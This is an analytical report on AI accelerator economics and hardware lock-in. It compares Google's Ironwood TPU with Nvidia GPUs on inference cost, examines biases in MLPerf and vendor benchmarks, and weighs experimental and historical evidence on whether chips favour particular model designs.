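SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, an open-source benchmark that measures popular open models on many chips across the range from high throughput to high interactivity. In September 2026 SemiAnalysis published the first outside test of Ironwood, the first TPU that Google sells for other companies to run their own inference on. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compared Ironwood with two GPUs from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, the B200 and the newer B300. All three chips ran Qwen3.5, an open model with 397 billion weights, in 8-bit precision.

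| Measure | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens, 100 tokens per second per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Cost per million tokens, median response time of 20 seconds | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |
| Tokens per second per chip, 20 tokens per second per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Average wait for the first token at that setting (seconds) | 5.41 | 3.75 | 2.40 |

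At 100 tokens per second per user, Ironwood's tokens cost 19% less than the B200's and 34% less than the B300's. Its advantage was largest at 20 tokens per second, where it delivered 50% more tokens per dollar than the B200 and 96% more than the B300, though its users waited longest for an answer to begin. The B200 was cheaper over a small range of median response times around 30 seconds.

Ironwood's advantage came mainly from its lower hourly cost. Ibarra and colleagues report that it did not beat the GPUs on raw throughput over most of the range. They estimate that Ironwood costs Google $1.03 an hour, and using that figure instead of an outside buyer's price raises its lead over the B200 at the slow setting from 50.4% to 76.7%. An outside buyer must therefore pay about $1.21 an hour. The same arithmetic gives about $1.73 for the B200 and $2.26 for the B300. Combined with the costs at 100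 tokens per second per user, these prices imply that Ironwood processed about 1,860 tokens a second, the B200 about 2,170 and the B300 about 2,270. The B200 was about 17% faster than Ironwood but cost 43% more an hour.

SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* compares two costs for the same TPU. Internal cost is what Google spends on a chip it designed, while external cost adds the margin that Google charges a customer. A laboratory choosing between suppliers should use the external cost. The internal cost explains why Google would use its own chips, but comparing it with the cost of an Nvidia GPU does not measure how good the TPU's design is, because the GPU's cost includes Nvidia's profit. A company that designed a chip exactly as efficient as Nvidia's B200 would also have a large internal cost advantage.

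The test left out several methods that large services use to save money:

- **Speculative decoding**, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all in one pass. The answer is the same, but the chip reads the weights from memory fewer times.
- **Disaggregated serving**, which puts prompts and answers on separate groups of chips so that engineers can tune each group for its own work.
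- **Cache offloading**, which moves the records of users' conversations from high-bandwidth memory to cheaper memory.

Google uses disaggregated serving for its own Gemini models but had not finished a version for outside customers, while Nvidia's customers already had one. Ibarra and colleagues compared Ironwood without disaggregated serving to a GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, with it. The two were about equal at short and long response times, but in between, the GB300 delivered about 30% more performance per dollar, even with Ironwood priced at Google's internal cost. The researchers expect Ironwood to catch up once the missing software is ready.

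Precision also affects which chip leads. Ironwood has no circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, so Nvidia's GPUs keep the lead when they run a model in 4 bits. Ibarra and colleagues consider the 8-bit comparison the fair one because 4-bit models lose some quality. But Nvidia designed its recent GPUs around 4-bit arithmetic, and Dally argues that Nvidia's 4-bit format is nearly as accurate as six bits. An 8-bit test therefore leaves out one of the main features Blackwell buyers pay for, though some customers would refuse to run models in 4 bits. Measuring the model's accuracy in both formats and comparing costs at equal accuracy would settle the question, at least for that model.

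The choice of model probably helped Ironwood too. Google picked Qwen3.5 as the first model for its new software, and its engineers and their partners spent hundreds of hours optimizing it. Other models, such as OpenAI's open model gpt-oss, fit the chip less well. Ironwood multiplies matrices on a 256 × 256 grid and fills any unused cells with zeros. Because gpt-oss splits its attention operation into pieces only 64 numbers wide, it could use at most a quarter of the grid in that step. GPUs multiply matrices in small blocks, so they waste almost no capacity there. Ibarra and colleagues call it rational for Google to start with models that suit the hardware, but this makes the result closer to Ironwood's best case than to its average.

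The test also consisted of single questions and answers, which were no longer the most common kind of work. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that long conversations in which an AI agent takes many steps now make up most commercial inference traffic. The AgentX benchmark replays recorded coding sessions with a median input of 140,000 tokens, nearly all of which a server can reuse from earlier steps if it has somewhere to store them. That makes cache offloading much more important than it was in the September test. In November, *The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) extended the TPU comparison to agent workloads, and Nvidia made a counter-submission.

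### TileRT and the dataflow chips

TileRT avoids most of a GPU's start-up delays by compiling the whole model into one program that starts once and keeps running. In August 2026 SemiAnalysis measured TileRT at 340 tokens per second per user on eight ordinary B200s, with prompts of 8,000 tokens. The fastest earlier GPU result was 181, from a GB300 rack with 4-bit weights and speculative decoding. The fastest earlier result at 8-bit precision, which TileRT used, was 114.

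TileRT's extra speed reduces total output. It was 2.2 times as fast for one user as an ordinary GB300 setup, which gave each user 154 tokens per second. But TileRT processed only about 160 tokens per second per GPU, a third less than the ordinary setup's 240 or so. Each eight-GPU TileRT server also answers only one request at a time. TileRT is therefore useful mainly to companies whose customers pay extra for speed, and the Chinese companies Xiaomi and Z.ai already use it for their premium services.

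Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova target the same customers with different dataflow chips. Cerebras and Groq rely on memory built into the chip, and Cerebras spreads the model across about 900,000 small cores. SambaNova arranges its circuits to match the model's structure. It also adds high-bandwidth and ordinary memory to its on-chip memory, which gives it more room for large models.

SemiAnalysis notes that Cerebras still serves a 70-billion-weight model at speeds no eight-GPU server can reach, however good its software. The memory roofline limits the GPU server. If it must read all 70 billion 8-bit weights for every token, eight B200s with a combined bandwidth of 64,000 gigabytes per second can produce at most about 914 tokens a second for one user without speculative decoding. A single Cerebras wafer has more than 300 times the bandwidth of all eight GPUs combined.

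SemiAnalysis nevertheless expects TileRT to take business from the dataflow chips, mainly because GPUs are easier to reassign. A company can move a GPU from fast service to cheap service within the hour as demand changes. If it buys dataflow chips, it has to guess months ahead how many customers will pay for speed, and a wrong guess leaves it with either idle machines or customers it can't serve. SemiAnalysis did not measure TileRT against dataflow chips. It tested TileRT against other GPU results and compared it with dataflow chips only by their design.

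TileRT fixes its whole schedule in advance, so a new attention method can make much of that schedule useless, a weakness it shares with dataflow chips. In August 2026 it supported only GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, and SemiAnalysis had already retired GLM-5.1 from its main benchmark. Fast specialized software can therefore favor established model designs, as specialized hardware does.

### MLPerf and the effect of software

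MLCommons, a consortium with more than 130 members, publishes MLPerf, the chip industry's best-known set of benchmarks. Companies submit their own results for peer review. The inference tests include an offline scenario, in which a system has all the requests at the start and can process them in any order, and a server scenario, in which requests keep arriving and the system has to answer within a time limit.

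Successive rounds repeat some tests, so they can reveal how much faster the same hardware has become. In version 6.0, published in April 2026, Nvidia compared its GB300 racks with their results from six months earlier:

| Test | Earlier tokens per second per GPU | April 2026 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, server | 2,907 | 8,064 | 2.77× |
| DeepSeek-R1, offline | 5,842 | 9,821 | 1.68× |
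| Llama 3.1 405B, server | 170 | 259 | 1.52× |
| Llama 3.1 405B, offline | 224 | 271 | 1.21× |

The chips were the same, so the gains came from software. Nvidia credits faster GPU programs, the merging of several small programs into one, and a more even division of users' prompts among GPUs. The server scenario, which limits response time, gained more than the offline one. DeepSeek-R1's server speed rose from half its offline speed in the earlier round to 82% of it by April. Much of the improvement therefore came from keeping the GPU busy while still answering on time. Difficulty doing both had also held back the K80 in Google's tests.

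The 2.77-fold gain is also unusually large. The earlier DeepSeek-R1 results came from the GB300's first MLPerf round, when its software was new, and the older Llama model gained much less. But even a 1.5-fold gain in six months is as large as Ironwood's best advantage over the B200. A benchmark that runs one chip with mature software and another with new software could easily reverse their ranking.

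MLCommons published version 6.1 in September 2026. HardverFokusz.hu's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* (2026), an article on a Hungarian hardware site, reports further gains of up to 1.6-fold from Nvidia's software since April. The same round included Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, which was 95% faster than the GB300 in a 72-GPU system.

### Who enters, and who tunes

Companies choose which MLPerf tests to enter and have good reason to skip those they expect to lose, so the published results tend to overstate how well their chips do in general. According to Key Context's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*, only Nvidia's platform had results for every model in version 6.0, the April 2026 inference round. The other accelerators in that round came from AMD and Intel. Google entered an older TPU, Trillium, in April 2025, but it entered no TPU in the next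 round and did not enter Ironwood in version 6.0. The version 6.0 results therefore do not compare any GPU with a cloud company's custom chip.

A missing result is weak evidence that a chip is slow. Ironwood did well on InferenceX five months later. In September, Google's software for running outside models on TPUs was still in a private test, so Google may not have had a version ready for public comparison. AMD skipped DeepSeek-R1 in April and told Key Context that it planned to enter later. In September it had the fastest DeepSeek-R1 system in both the offline and server scenarios.

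AMD got that win with a cluster of 512 GPUs, while Nvidia's largest system had 288. MLPerf's main figure is the output of the whole system, so a bigger cluster can win with slower chips. Dividing by the number of chips gives a fairer estimate, though Nvidia notes that this is not an official MLPerf measure. The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* describes a similar problem in version 6.0, where the three chipmakers used different configurations, models and scenarios and each promoted the results that suited it.

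Google entered Ironwood in a round of MLPerf's training benchmark, which measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set accuracy. In November 2026, Google (2026) reported ten results in that round, divided between Ironwood TPUs and Nvidia GPUs that it rents out. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, a post on Nvidia's blog (Koparkar, 2026), reports that Nvidia had the fastest result on every test and was the only platform with results on all of them. IEEE Spectrum's *Nvidia’s Blackwell Conquers Largest LLM Training Benchmark* reports that Google entered Trillium in a single test, image generation, in an earlier training round.

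CPUs are almost absent from these benchmarks. According to NAND Research's *MLPerf 6.0 Inference*, Intel is the only maker of server processors to enter results for a CPU without an accelerator. The benchmarks therefore provide little evidence for the chokepoint argument, which depends on the gap between accelerators and CPUs. Google's 2015 tests are still unusually detailed on that gap, but both kinds of chip have changed a great deal since.

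Tuning creates a second bias, because vendors assign their best engineers to benchmark entries and an ordinary customer may not get the same speed from the same chip. NAND Research reports that AMD's partners, including Dell and Oracle, came within 4% of AMD's own MLPerf results, which is some evidence that other companies can match a vendor's speed. But those partners sell or rent AMD's hardware and probably had AMD's help.

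Vendors also help write the tests. MLCommons' *Congratulations to MLPerf Inference v6.0* names an Nvidia engineer as a co-chair of the group that created the text-to-video test, and Nvidia thanks the same engineer in its account of its own entries. Nvidia was the only company to enter all the new tests in that round. A company that helps design a test can prepare for it earlier, but vendor involvement doesn't mean the tests are unfair, because competitors also sit on the task forces and review the results.

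### One GPU, five speedups

The choice of test can change the result even when one company makes both chips. All five comparisons in the table are of Nvidia's Vera Rubin against its Blackwell generation, and the reported gains range from 2-fold to 30-fold.

| Benchmark | Blackwell system | Measure | Vera Rubin's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLPerf Training v6.1 | GB300 | Speed per GPU | Up to 2× |
| MLPerf Inference v6.1 | GB300 | Speed of a 72-GPU system | 1.95× |
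| InferenceX, DeepSeek-R1 | GB200 | Throughput per megawatt | 5.4× |
| MLPerf Endpoints, Kimi K3 | GB300 | Throughput per kilowatt | More than 10× |
| AgentX, run by Nvidia | GB300 | Throughput per megawatt | Up to 30× |

The third figure comes from *Vera Rubin NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72* (Ibarra, Shan and Nishball, 2026), which tested early samples and also found five times the performance per dollar. The last comes from Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, which uses sessions recorded by SemiAnalysis but Nvidia's own measurements.

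The fourth comparison is the easiest to analyze, because Nvidia (2026) published the details in a footnote. MLPerf Endpoints is a new benchmark that sends coding and office tasks to a system as an agent would, and the comparison requires at least 50 tokens per second per user. Vera Rubin used 32 GPUs and 100.89 kilowatts to process 41,414 tokens per second for 1,024 simultaneous requests. The GB300 used 48 GPUs and 60 kilowatts to process 2,210 tokens per second for 48 requests. Dividing throughput by power gives 410 tokens per second per kilowatt for Vera Rubin and 37 for the GB300, a ratio of 11.

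In that comparison, the GB300 handled only one request per GPU, which inflates the ratio because each read of the model's weights served very few users. It also ran at 56 tokens per second per user, faster than the minimum, so a setting closer to 50 might have served more people and narrowed the gap. The Vera Rubin result was provisional, and MLCommons had not yet verified it. The ratio is also specific to work with long contexts, which in this benchmark grow from a median of about 30,000 tokens at an agent's first response to about 200,000 by its three-hundredth.

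All five of these figures could be correct. Vera Rubin's advantage seems to be larger for long agent sessions at high interactivity than for training. But a vendor can report almost any gain within this range by choosing the workload, the minimum speed and the unit of measurement.

### The gap between custom chips and GPUs

For ordinary inference, the cost gap between Google's custom chip and Nvidia GPUs of a similar generation now seems to be less than a factor of two, and either side can come out ahead. Google's Ironwood does best at 8-bit precision and low interactivity (few tokens per second for each user), where it delivers 96% more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's B300. At higher interactivity, its lead over the B200 is 23%. With Nvidia's full software stack, the GB300 delivers about 30% more tokens per dollar than Ironwood over part of the range, and Nvidia also leads at 4-bit precision.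 Amazon advertises a 30–40% advantage for its own chips, which is also less than a factor of two. A decade earlier, Google's first TPU was about 15 times as fast as the GPU it was compared with.

Dataflow chips are a partial exception. Their on-chip memory lets them answer a single user faster than GPUs can, at least on models small enough to fit in it. This advantage applies to a narrow part of the market and comes at a high price per token.

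Much of Ironwood's advantage over Nvidia's B200 comes from its lower hourly cost rather than its speed, so Nvidia could remove that advantage by charging less. The hourly cost of a B200 would have to fall by about 19% to match Ironwood at 100 tokens per second per user, and by about a third at 20. The chip's price would have to fall by a larger percentage, because the hourly cost also covers power and buildings. Google could respond by cutting its own price, since its internal cost is estimated to be about 15% below what outside buyers pay. Customers would then gain from the competition even if few of them left Nvidia and the market stayed concentrated.

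Release timing could matter more than Google's or Nvidia's prices. A 50% advantage over a Blackwell GPU disappears if Vera Rubin delivers five times Blackwell's performance per dollar. Google's next inference chip, the TPU 8i, adds 4-bit arithmetic and three times as much on-chip memory. Ibarra and colleagues expect it to compete with Vera Rubin but have not yet tested it. To keep its customers, Google has to release each new TPU, with working software, at about the same time as Nvidia's next GPU.

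## Experiments on moving code and model designs between chips

InferenceX measures chips running models that engineers have already adapted to them. The results don't include the work of adapting a model, such as the hundreds of hours that Google's engineers and their partners spent on Qwen3.5 before the Ironwood test. The results also leave out models that nobody adapted because the chips suited them badly. The lock-in claim is about this work and these missing models, and researchers have tested it by moving code between chips and by comparing model designs on one chip.

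The claim combines three kinds of lock-in, and each needs its own test.

| Kind of lock-in | What is hard to leave | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | One company's software, mainly Nvidia's CUDA | Run the same code on another company's chip |
| Transformer | The dominant design for language models | Run a rival design on the same chip |
| Matrix multiplication | The operation that accelerators do best | Run a model that relies on something else on both an accelerator and a CPU |

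A company can end one kind of dependence and still have another. If it moved its chatbot from Nvidia's GPUs to Google's TPUs, it would no longer need CUDA, but the chatbot would still run on a transformer. If it replaced the transformer with another design that relies on large matrix multiplications, it would still need an accelerator.

### Moving functions from a GPU to a TPU

Developers write models in a framework, a software library of ready-made operations. The framework runs each operation by calling a kernel, a small program tuned for one kind of chip. On Nvidia's GPUs, kernels generally use CUDA. A new chip needs its own version of every kernel a model uses, so vendor lock-in depends largely on how many good kernels exist for rival chips.

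In *The Grand Illusion*, Mince, Dinh and colleagues (2023) measured how much code still works when moved between chips. They listed every function in three frameworks: 2,898 in PyTorch, which came from Meta, and 2,718 in TensorFlow and 1,091 in JAX, both from Google. They ranked the functions by their frequency in a large public collection of Python code. From each framework they took the 20 most common functions and five random ones from each tenth of the ranking. Dropping duplicates and functions without a usable test left 63 to 65 functions per framework.

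For each function, the researchers used the framework's own test, cut it down to the necessary code and ran it three times on an Nvidia T4 GPU and on a third-generation TPU. They counted a function as failing if any of its tests failed, and stopped any test that took longer than 15 minutes.

| Framework | Functions tested | Failed on GPU | Failed on TPU | Functions timed on both | Slower on TPU |
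|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow | 65 | 22% | 29% | 51 | 96% |
| PyTorch | 63 | 8% | 44% | 43 | 100% |
| JAX | 63 | 2% | 3% | 61 | 8% |

PyTorch did worst, with 28 of its 63 functions failing at least partly on the TPU. Of the 43 that the researchers could time on both chips, 35 (81%) ran more than ten times slower on the TPU. In JAX, 56 of 61 functions (92%) ran faster on the TPU. The GPU in the comparison, the T4, was a small chip intended for inference, so part of JAX's gain probably came from using a more powerful chip.

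Missing kernels were the most common cause of failure, accounting for over 60% of the failures in TensorFlow and JAX. In PyTorch, more than 30% of failures involved number formats that the software did not support on that chip. Among PyTorch's 20 most common functions, 46% failed on the TPU, slightly more than in the whole sample. Repeating the tests on a newer GPU, the A100, changed the failure rates by only about one percentage point.

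On the same TPU, 3% of JAX functions failed, compared with 44% of PyTorch functions. The two samples contained different functions, so the comparison isn't exact, but a gap this large suggests that the obstacle was software rather than the TPU itself. Google built JAX around XLA, the compiler that translates operations into TPU instructions, while PyTorch's support for XLA came later, in a separate library.

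The timings need more caution than the failure rates. PyTorch's argsort, which finds the sorted order of a list, took 0.157 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 on the TPU, about 6,000 times as long. A convolution, which does much more arithmetic, took 46 milliseconds on the GPU and 67 on the TPU, only 1.5 times as long. Fixed delays would produce this pattern. Mince and colleagues suggest that the delays likely come from copying data between the CPU and the TPU and from recompiling a kernel whenever its input changes shape. A training run repeats the same steps many times, so it can compile a kernel once and reuse it. If compilation caused all of argsort's extra time, spreading it over 10,000 steps would add less than 0.1 milliseconds to each. The researchers note that long training runs differ from their short tests, so the 81% figure is weak evidence of how much slower a whole model would train.

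Mince and colleagues also conclude that poor portability keeps researchers from trying unusual ideas, an effect that one of them, Sara Hooker, calls the hardware lottery. Their tests measured portability but not how researchers responded when it was poor.

### What changed by 2026

Google has since replaced the software behind PyTorch's poor results, PyTorch/XLA, a 2020 package that connected PyTorch to TPUs. According to Simpson (2026), in *Introducing TorchTPU*, developers using PyTorch/XLA had to mark which parts of their code to compile and then wait a long time for the compiler. The package also lacked eager mode, which runs each operation as soon as the program reaches it and makes errors easier to find.

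Google began TorchTPU in mid-2025 with Meta's PyTorch team and released it as open source in October 2026. According to PyTorch's documentation, it will replace PyTorch/XLA. TorchTPU supports about 450 of PyTorch's underlying operations. To move a model, a developer should only have to change the device name in the code from "cuda" to "tpu". The TorchTPU team reports that the 5,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, run without further work.

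Amazon released a similar package, TorchNeuron, the same week. It runs PyTorch code on Trainium chips after a basic configuration change, according to *Amazon challenges Nvidia’s software advantage with new tool* (Bishop, 2026). Amazon is also contributing code to PyTorch to separate PyTorch's features from Nvidia's chips, according to a Chinese news report, *谷歌开源 TorchTPU，挑战英伟达 AI 生态主导地位* (杨, 2026). The same report cites an estimate that 85% of AI applications use PyTorch, so better PyTorch support matters more for vendor lock-in than any improvement to JAX.

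The 44% failure rate is therefore out of date, but TorchTPU's test was also easier. Mince and colleagues sampled individual functions because a sample of popular models would favor work that already had good support. TorchTPU's test used the 5,000 most downloaded models, so it shows that established designs now move easily to a TPU, but not whether a researcher's unusual operation would.

A model that runs on a new chip may still run slowly. Simpson writes that changing the device name in the code is not enough to reach a TPU's peak speed, because the model's matrix shapes, operations and division among chips may suit GPUs. For example, the attention step in OpenAI's gpt-oss can use at most a quarter of Ironwood's grid. According to the Chinese technology outlet 智东西, the best result Google reports for training with TorchTPU is 52% of the chip's peak arithmetic speed, on Qwen3-8B (*谷歌联手Meta奇袭英伟达，开源TorchTPU，给PyTorch代码搬家*,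 2026). Qwen3-8B is a standard transformer, so a less common design might do worse.

Getting the remaining speed still takes specialists. SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* notes that TorchTPU's kernels remain specific to TPUs. The developers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, had to write a new attention kernel when they moved it to TPUs. They also had to reconcile vLLM, which gave each chip its own program, with the TPU's compiler, which expected every chip to run the same one. According to EconoTimes' *Amazon Plans TorchNeuron Beta to Bring PyTorch to Trainium Chips* (2026), Amazon and Deepgram, a speech-recognition company, reported gains on Trainium2 after months of tuning.

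AI agents may make it easier to move code between chips. Google has released agent tools that help developers move applications to TPUs and fix the errors that come up. Writing kernels suits AI agents because a program can check whether a new kernel gives the right answer and how fast it runs. Making kernels easier to write would weaken vendor lock-in and help unusual model designs, which suffer most from missing kernels. But Nvidia can use the same agents to improve its CUDA kernels, so its lead in speed could last longer than its lead in compatibility.

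The largest AI companies have already shown that they don't have to rely on Nvidia alone. Google trains Gemini on TPUs, and Anthropic uses TPUs, Trainium and Nvidia GPUs. Vendor lock-in now comes mostly from the engineering time needed to switch chips. Companies with huge computing bills can spread that work over many chips, so lock-in is strongest for small teams and for anyone who needs new kernels.

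### Rival designs on the same chip

A transformer consists mainly of attention and feed-forward layers that process each token separately. In attention, the arithmetic for reading a prompt grows with the square of the prompt's length, and the key-value cache also grows as the text gets longer.

State-space models avoid the growing cache by compressing everything read so far into a fixed-size summary, which they update with each token. The summary can lose details that a transformer would look up in its cache, but its size suits a chip short of memory bandwidth. Albert Gu and Tri Dao designed Mamba, the best-known state-space model, around a step-by-step update that made poor use of accelerators' matrix units. In 2024 they redesigned it as Mamba-2, which mostly uses matrix multiplications but restricts how the summary can change. The hardware influenced the form state-space models took, though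 it did not exclude them.

Diffusion language models differ in another way. They start with a block of masked or random tokens and revise the whole block over several passes. Suppose a diffusion model writes 256 tokens in 16 passes, while an ordinary model writes them one at a time:

| | One token at a time | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Times the chip reads the weights | 256 | 16 |
| Operations per byte of weights read | 2 | 512 |
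| Total arithmetic (relative) | 1 | 16 |

Nvidia's B200 needs 1,250 operations per byte to reach its peak speed, so memory limits the chip in both cases. For a single user, the diffusion model would take a sixteenth as long as the ordinary model, ignoring the key-value cache. With hundreds of users, the ordinary model already reuses each weight for many tokens, and the diffusion model's extra arithmetic could make it up to 16 times as expensive. The B200 is therefore better suited to the diffusion model for serving one user quickly and to the ordinary model for serving many users cheaply.

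Vendors already support both diffusion and state-space models to some degree. *Introducing TorchNeuron* (Simpson, 2026) lists both among frontier designs. LMSYS (2026), a research group that develops open-source AI software, reports that SGLang, another program for serving models, runs the image and video generators Flux and Wan on TPUs. Flux and Wan are diffusion models, but diffusion is a way of generating an output, and the network they use to do it is a transformer. The spread of diffusion models is therefore weak evidence that developers are leaving transformers.

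Showing that a chip supports a model design also doesn't show that the design is competitive on it. A direct test of transformer lock-in would train a transformer and a rival on the same data with the same amount of arithmetic, then compare their quality and speed on the same chip. If the rival matched the transformer's quality with less arithmetic but still ran slower, the cause would be the chip or its software.

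### A search through 1,942 designs

Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Co-Design Scaling Laws via Roofline Modelling for On-Device LLMs*, carried out a similar comparison among transformers. They wanted the best small language model for cars and robots, and tested 1,942 designs on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer for such machines. They treated the search as an optimization problem:

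$$\min_{\theta}\; L(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad T(\theta)\le T_{\text{budget}},\quad M(\theta)\le M_{\text{budget}}$$

Here *θ* is the design, including the number and width of its layers. *L* is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, *T* is its response time and *M* is the memory it needs. The researchers trained 170 of the designs on 10 billion tokens each and fitted a formula that predicts the loss from the design. The formula explained 95% of the variation in loss among designs they had held back. They predicted response time with the roofline model.

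Every one of the best designs, at every response time, was a mixture-of-experts model. Such a model divides its feed-forward layers into many blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Sun and colleagues' formulas for the number of weights in one layer explain why this works:

$$\text{read per token}=\left(2+\frac{2}{g}+3r\right)d^2\qquad\text{stored}=\left(2+\frac{2}{g}+\frac{3r}{\rho}\right)d^2$$

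The model's width is *d*, *r* is the relative size of the experts in use, *ρ* is the share of experts in use, and *g* measures how much the attention step shares its weights. With *g* = 4, *r* = 1 and a single expert, the layer stores and reads 5.5*d*² weights. With eight experts and one in use, it still reads 5.5*d*² but stores 26.5*d*², so the model has 4.8 times as many weights and takes no longer to generate a token.

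The limit is memory capacity. For devices with 4 to 8 gigabytes of memory, Sun and colleagues recommend using about 15% of the experts at a time in a model with 2 billion weights, and 25% in one with 500 million. Having fewer experts also helps when the chip reads a prompt, because each expert then processes more tokens and the chip reuses each weight it loads more often. About eight experts usually gave the shortest total response time.

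The best designs were also unusually shallow and wide, generally with fewer than 20 layers, and many had feed-forward layers narrower than the model's width instead of the usual four times that width. In a test of the method, one design that ran as fast on the Jetson as Qwen2.5-0.5B, an existing small model, was trained on the same data as that model. It had 19% lower perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next word.

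The search shows that a chip's limits can determine which transformer is best, but it compared only transformers, so it does not show lock-in to them. A state-space model might have beaten them all. Sun and colleagues also conclude that the best designs don't transfer between kinds of hardware, but they measured only one device serving one user at a time, so that conclusion rests mainly on their formulas. Data centers serve many users together, which changes the balance between arithmetic and memory, though mixture-of-experts models are common there too. GLM-5, for example, uses only about 42 billion of its 744 billion weights for each token.

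### Capsule networks and matrix multiplication

The capsule network, an alternative to the convolutional networks common in image recognition, is the best-documented example of a design poorly suited to matrix multiplication. A capsule is a group of neurons that together describe one part of an image, including its position and orientation. Capsules in one layer predict what the next layer should contain, and a procedure called routing gives more weight to predictions that agree.

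This design multiplies many small matrices instead of a few large ones. Multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices takes two multiplications for each number read, compared with 64 for 128 × 128 matrices. If every number came from off-chip memory, fetching them would use 320 picojoules per multiplication by Horowitz's figures, compared with 10 for the large matrices. Sharing weights between different parts of an image offsets some of this extra energy use if the software arranges the data well.

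*Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019), by Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google, argues that accelerators favor compilers that put great effort into a few large kernels, which makes new ideas harder to explore. Their convolutional capsules ran reasonably well on CPUs but badly on GPUs and TPUs, because capsules needed kernels that did not exist and the tools for generating new ones were weak. When Barham and Isard tried such tools on an ordinary convolution, after an hour of searching the result was still eight times slower than it should have been.

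The fastest way to run capsules in TensorFlow and PyTorch was to build them from the frameworks' existing operations, which meant copying and rearranging about 100 times as much data as the calculation required. According to *Learning with Capsules* (2022), a survey of the field, Barham and Isard's capsule model needed about a quarter of the arithmetic and a sixteenth of the weights of a comparable convolutional network, but it ran much slower and ran out of memory at much smaller sizes.

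Amdahl's law predicts that a design with less total arithmetic can still run slower on an accelerator, and capsule networks are a real example. Whether the chips or the software caused the slowdown is less clear. After about 17 minutes of searching, one kernel generator found a capsule kernel faster than the researchers' handwritten CUDA version, so the GPU could run capsules faster than that code did. But *CapsAcc* (2018), which describes a chip made for capsule networks, argues that existing accelerators could not run routing efficiently, even those with good matrix units.

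The software problem should be smaller now. Developers can write TPU kernels in Python-based languages and use them in TorchTPU, and AI agents may make this much less work. The newest fast software can still favor established model designs. TileRT, for example, supports only a short list of models.

### Sparse and multiplication-free models

Other researchers try to avoid most of the arithmetic. Sparse models set many weights to zero so that a chip can skip them. Nvidia's GPUs need these zeros in a fixed pattern, because scattered zeros would break up the regular flow of data. Mixture-of-experts models skip whole blocks of weights, and each remaining block is still a large matrix. This may be partly why they have become common while models with scattered zeros have not.

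Ternary models, such as Microsoft's BitNet, restrict each weight to −1, 0 or 1, so multiplying by a weight requires only an addition, a subtraction or nothing. By Horowitz's figures for 16-bit numbers, dropping the multiplication would save 73% of the energy used for arithmetic. A GPU with ordinary matrix units gets little of this saving because its circuits multiply anyway.

But ternary weights are also smaller, at about 1.6 bits each compared with 4 or 8 in most current models, so the chip reads 2.5 to 5 times less data per token. For GLM-5 on eight B200s, they would raise the ceiling for a single user from about 3,000 tokens per second to about 7,700, if the model lost no quality. Ternary models can therefore gain speed from their small size on existing GPUs, but they would need a new chip to also gain speed from avoiding multiplication.

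Event-driven chips, such as Intel's experimental Loihi, differ most from today's accelerators. Their neurons send a signal only when their input passes a threshold, so inactive parts of the network use little energy. The signals arrive at irregular times and places, which prevents the data reuse that makes GPUs efficient. A network designed for such a chip is therefore likely to run poorly on a GPU, even if the design is good.

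### Lock-in or weak demand

Vendor lock-in has the most direct experimental support, though it has weakened since 2023. The evidence for lock-in to matrix multiplication comes mostly from one family of models, and transformer lock-in remains largely untested. For all three, researchers could mistake a lack of interest for lock-in, because either would leave an idea with few users.

Researchers may have dropped capsule networks because GPUs ran them poorly or because the idea itself was weak. Supporters hoped that capsules would recognize objects in distorted images more reliably than convolutional networks. *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (Gu, Tresp and Hu, 2021) compared the two and rejected that claim. If the paper is right, researchers had a good reason to drop capsules however well GPUs ran them. Transformers may also provide part of what capsules promised,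 since *An Algorithm for Routing Capsules in All Domains* (2019) interprets its version of routing as a new kind of attention.

But slow hardware also makes an idea harder to improve. Convolutional networks had years of experiments on fast chips, while capsule researchers could test only small models. A comparison in 2021 therefore tested a mature design against one that had received much less work. Capsules might have lost anyway, but the experiment can't rule out that they lost because of the chips.

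Sales figures don't settle the question either. No company will mass-produce a capsule chip until enough people use capsules, and few people will use capsules until they run fast. The lack of such chips could therefore be due to lock-in or to capsules being a bad idea. Similarly, Google long kept most of its TPUs for itself, so their small share of outside customers could reflect limited supply as well as attachment to CUDA.

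The clearest sign of lock-in is a design that reaches the same quality with less arithmetic but takes more time. Capsules took more time, but their quality was in dispute. If a design needs as much arithmetic as a transformer to reach the same quality, there is no reason to blame the chips. Researchers can measure how much arithmetic a design needs at small scale on any hardware, as Sun and colleagues did with 170 small transformers, but a design that does well at that size may not do well at a thousand times the size.

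## Historical cases of hardware deciding which ideas succeeded first

A field can take decades to adopt one idea and drop another, and the outcome depends on money and data as well as chips. Historical cases cover that period, though nobody can rerun them with different hardware. Small training experiments can compare two model designs on one chip, but they cannot explain the field's choice.

Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, makes the best-known argument from history. She uses the term for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Her reasoning comes down to five steps:

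1. Researchers judge an idea by its results, which depend on the hardware and software they can use.
2. The hardware of any period does some kinds of computation far better than others.
3. Researchers can rarely change the hardware. A new chip takes two to three years and typically $30–80 million to develop, and it only pays if its main use lasts more than three years.
4. A good idea can therefore look like a failure for decades, while a worse one succeeds.
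5. Chips are becoming more specialized, so ideas that do not suit them will fall further behind.

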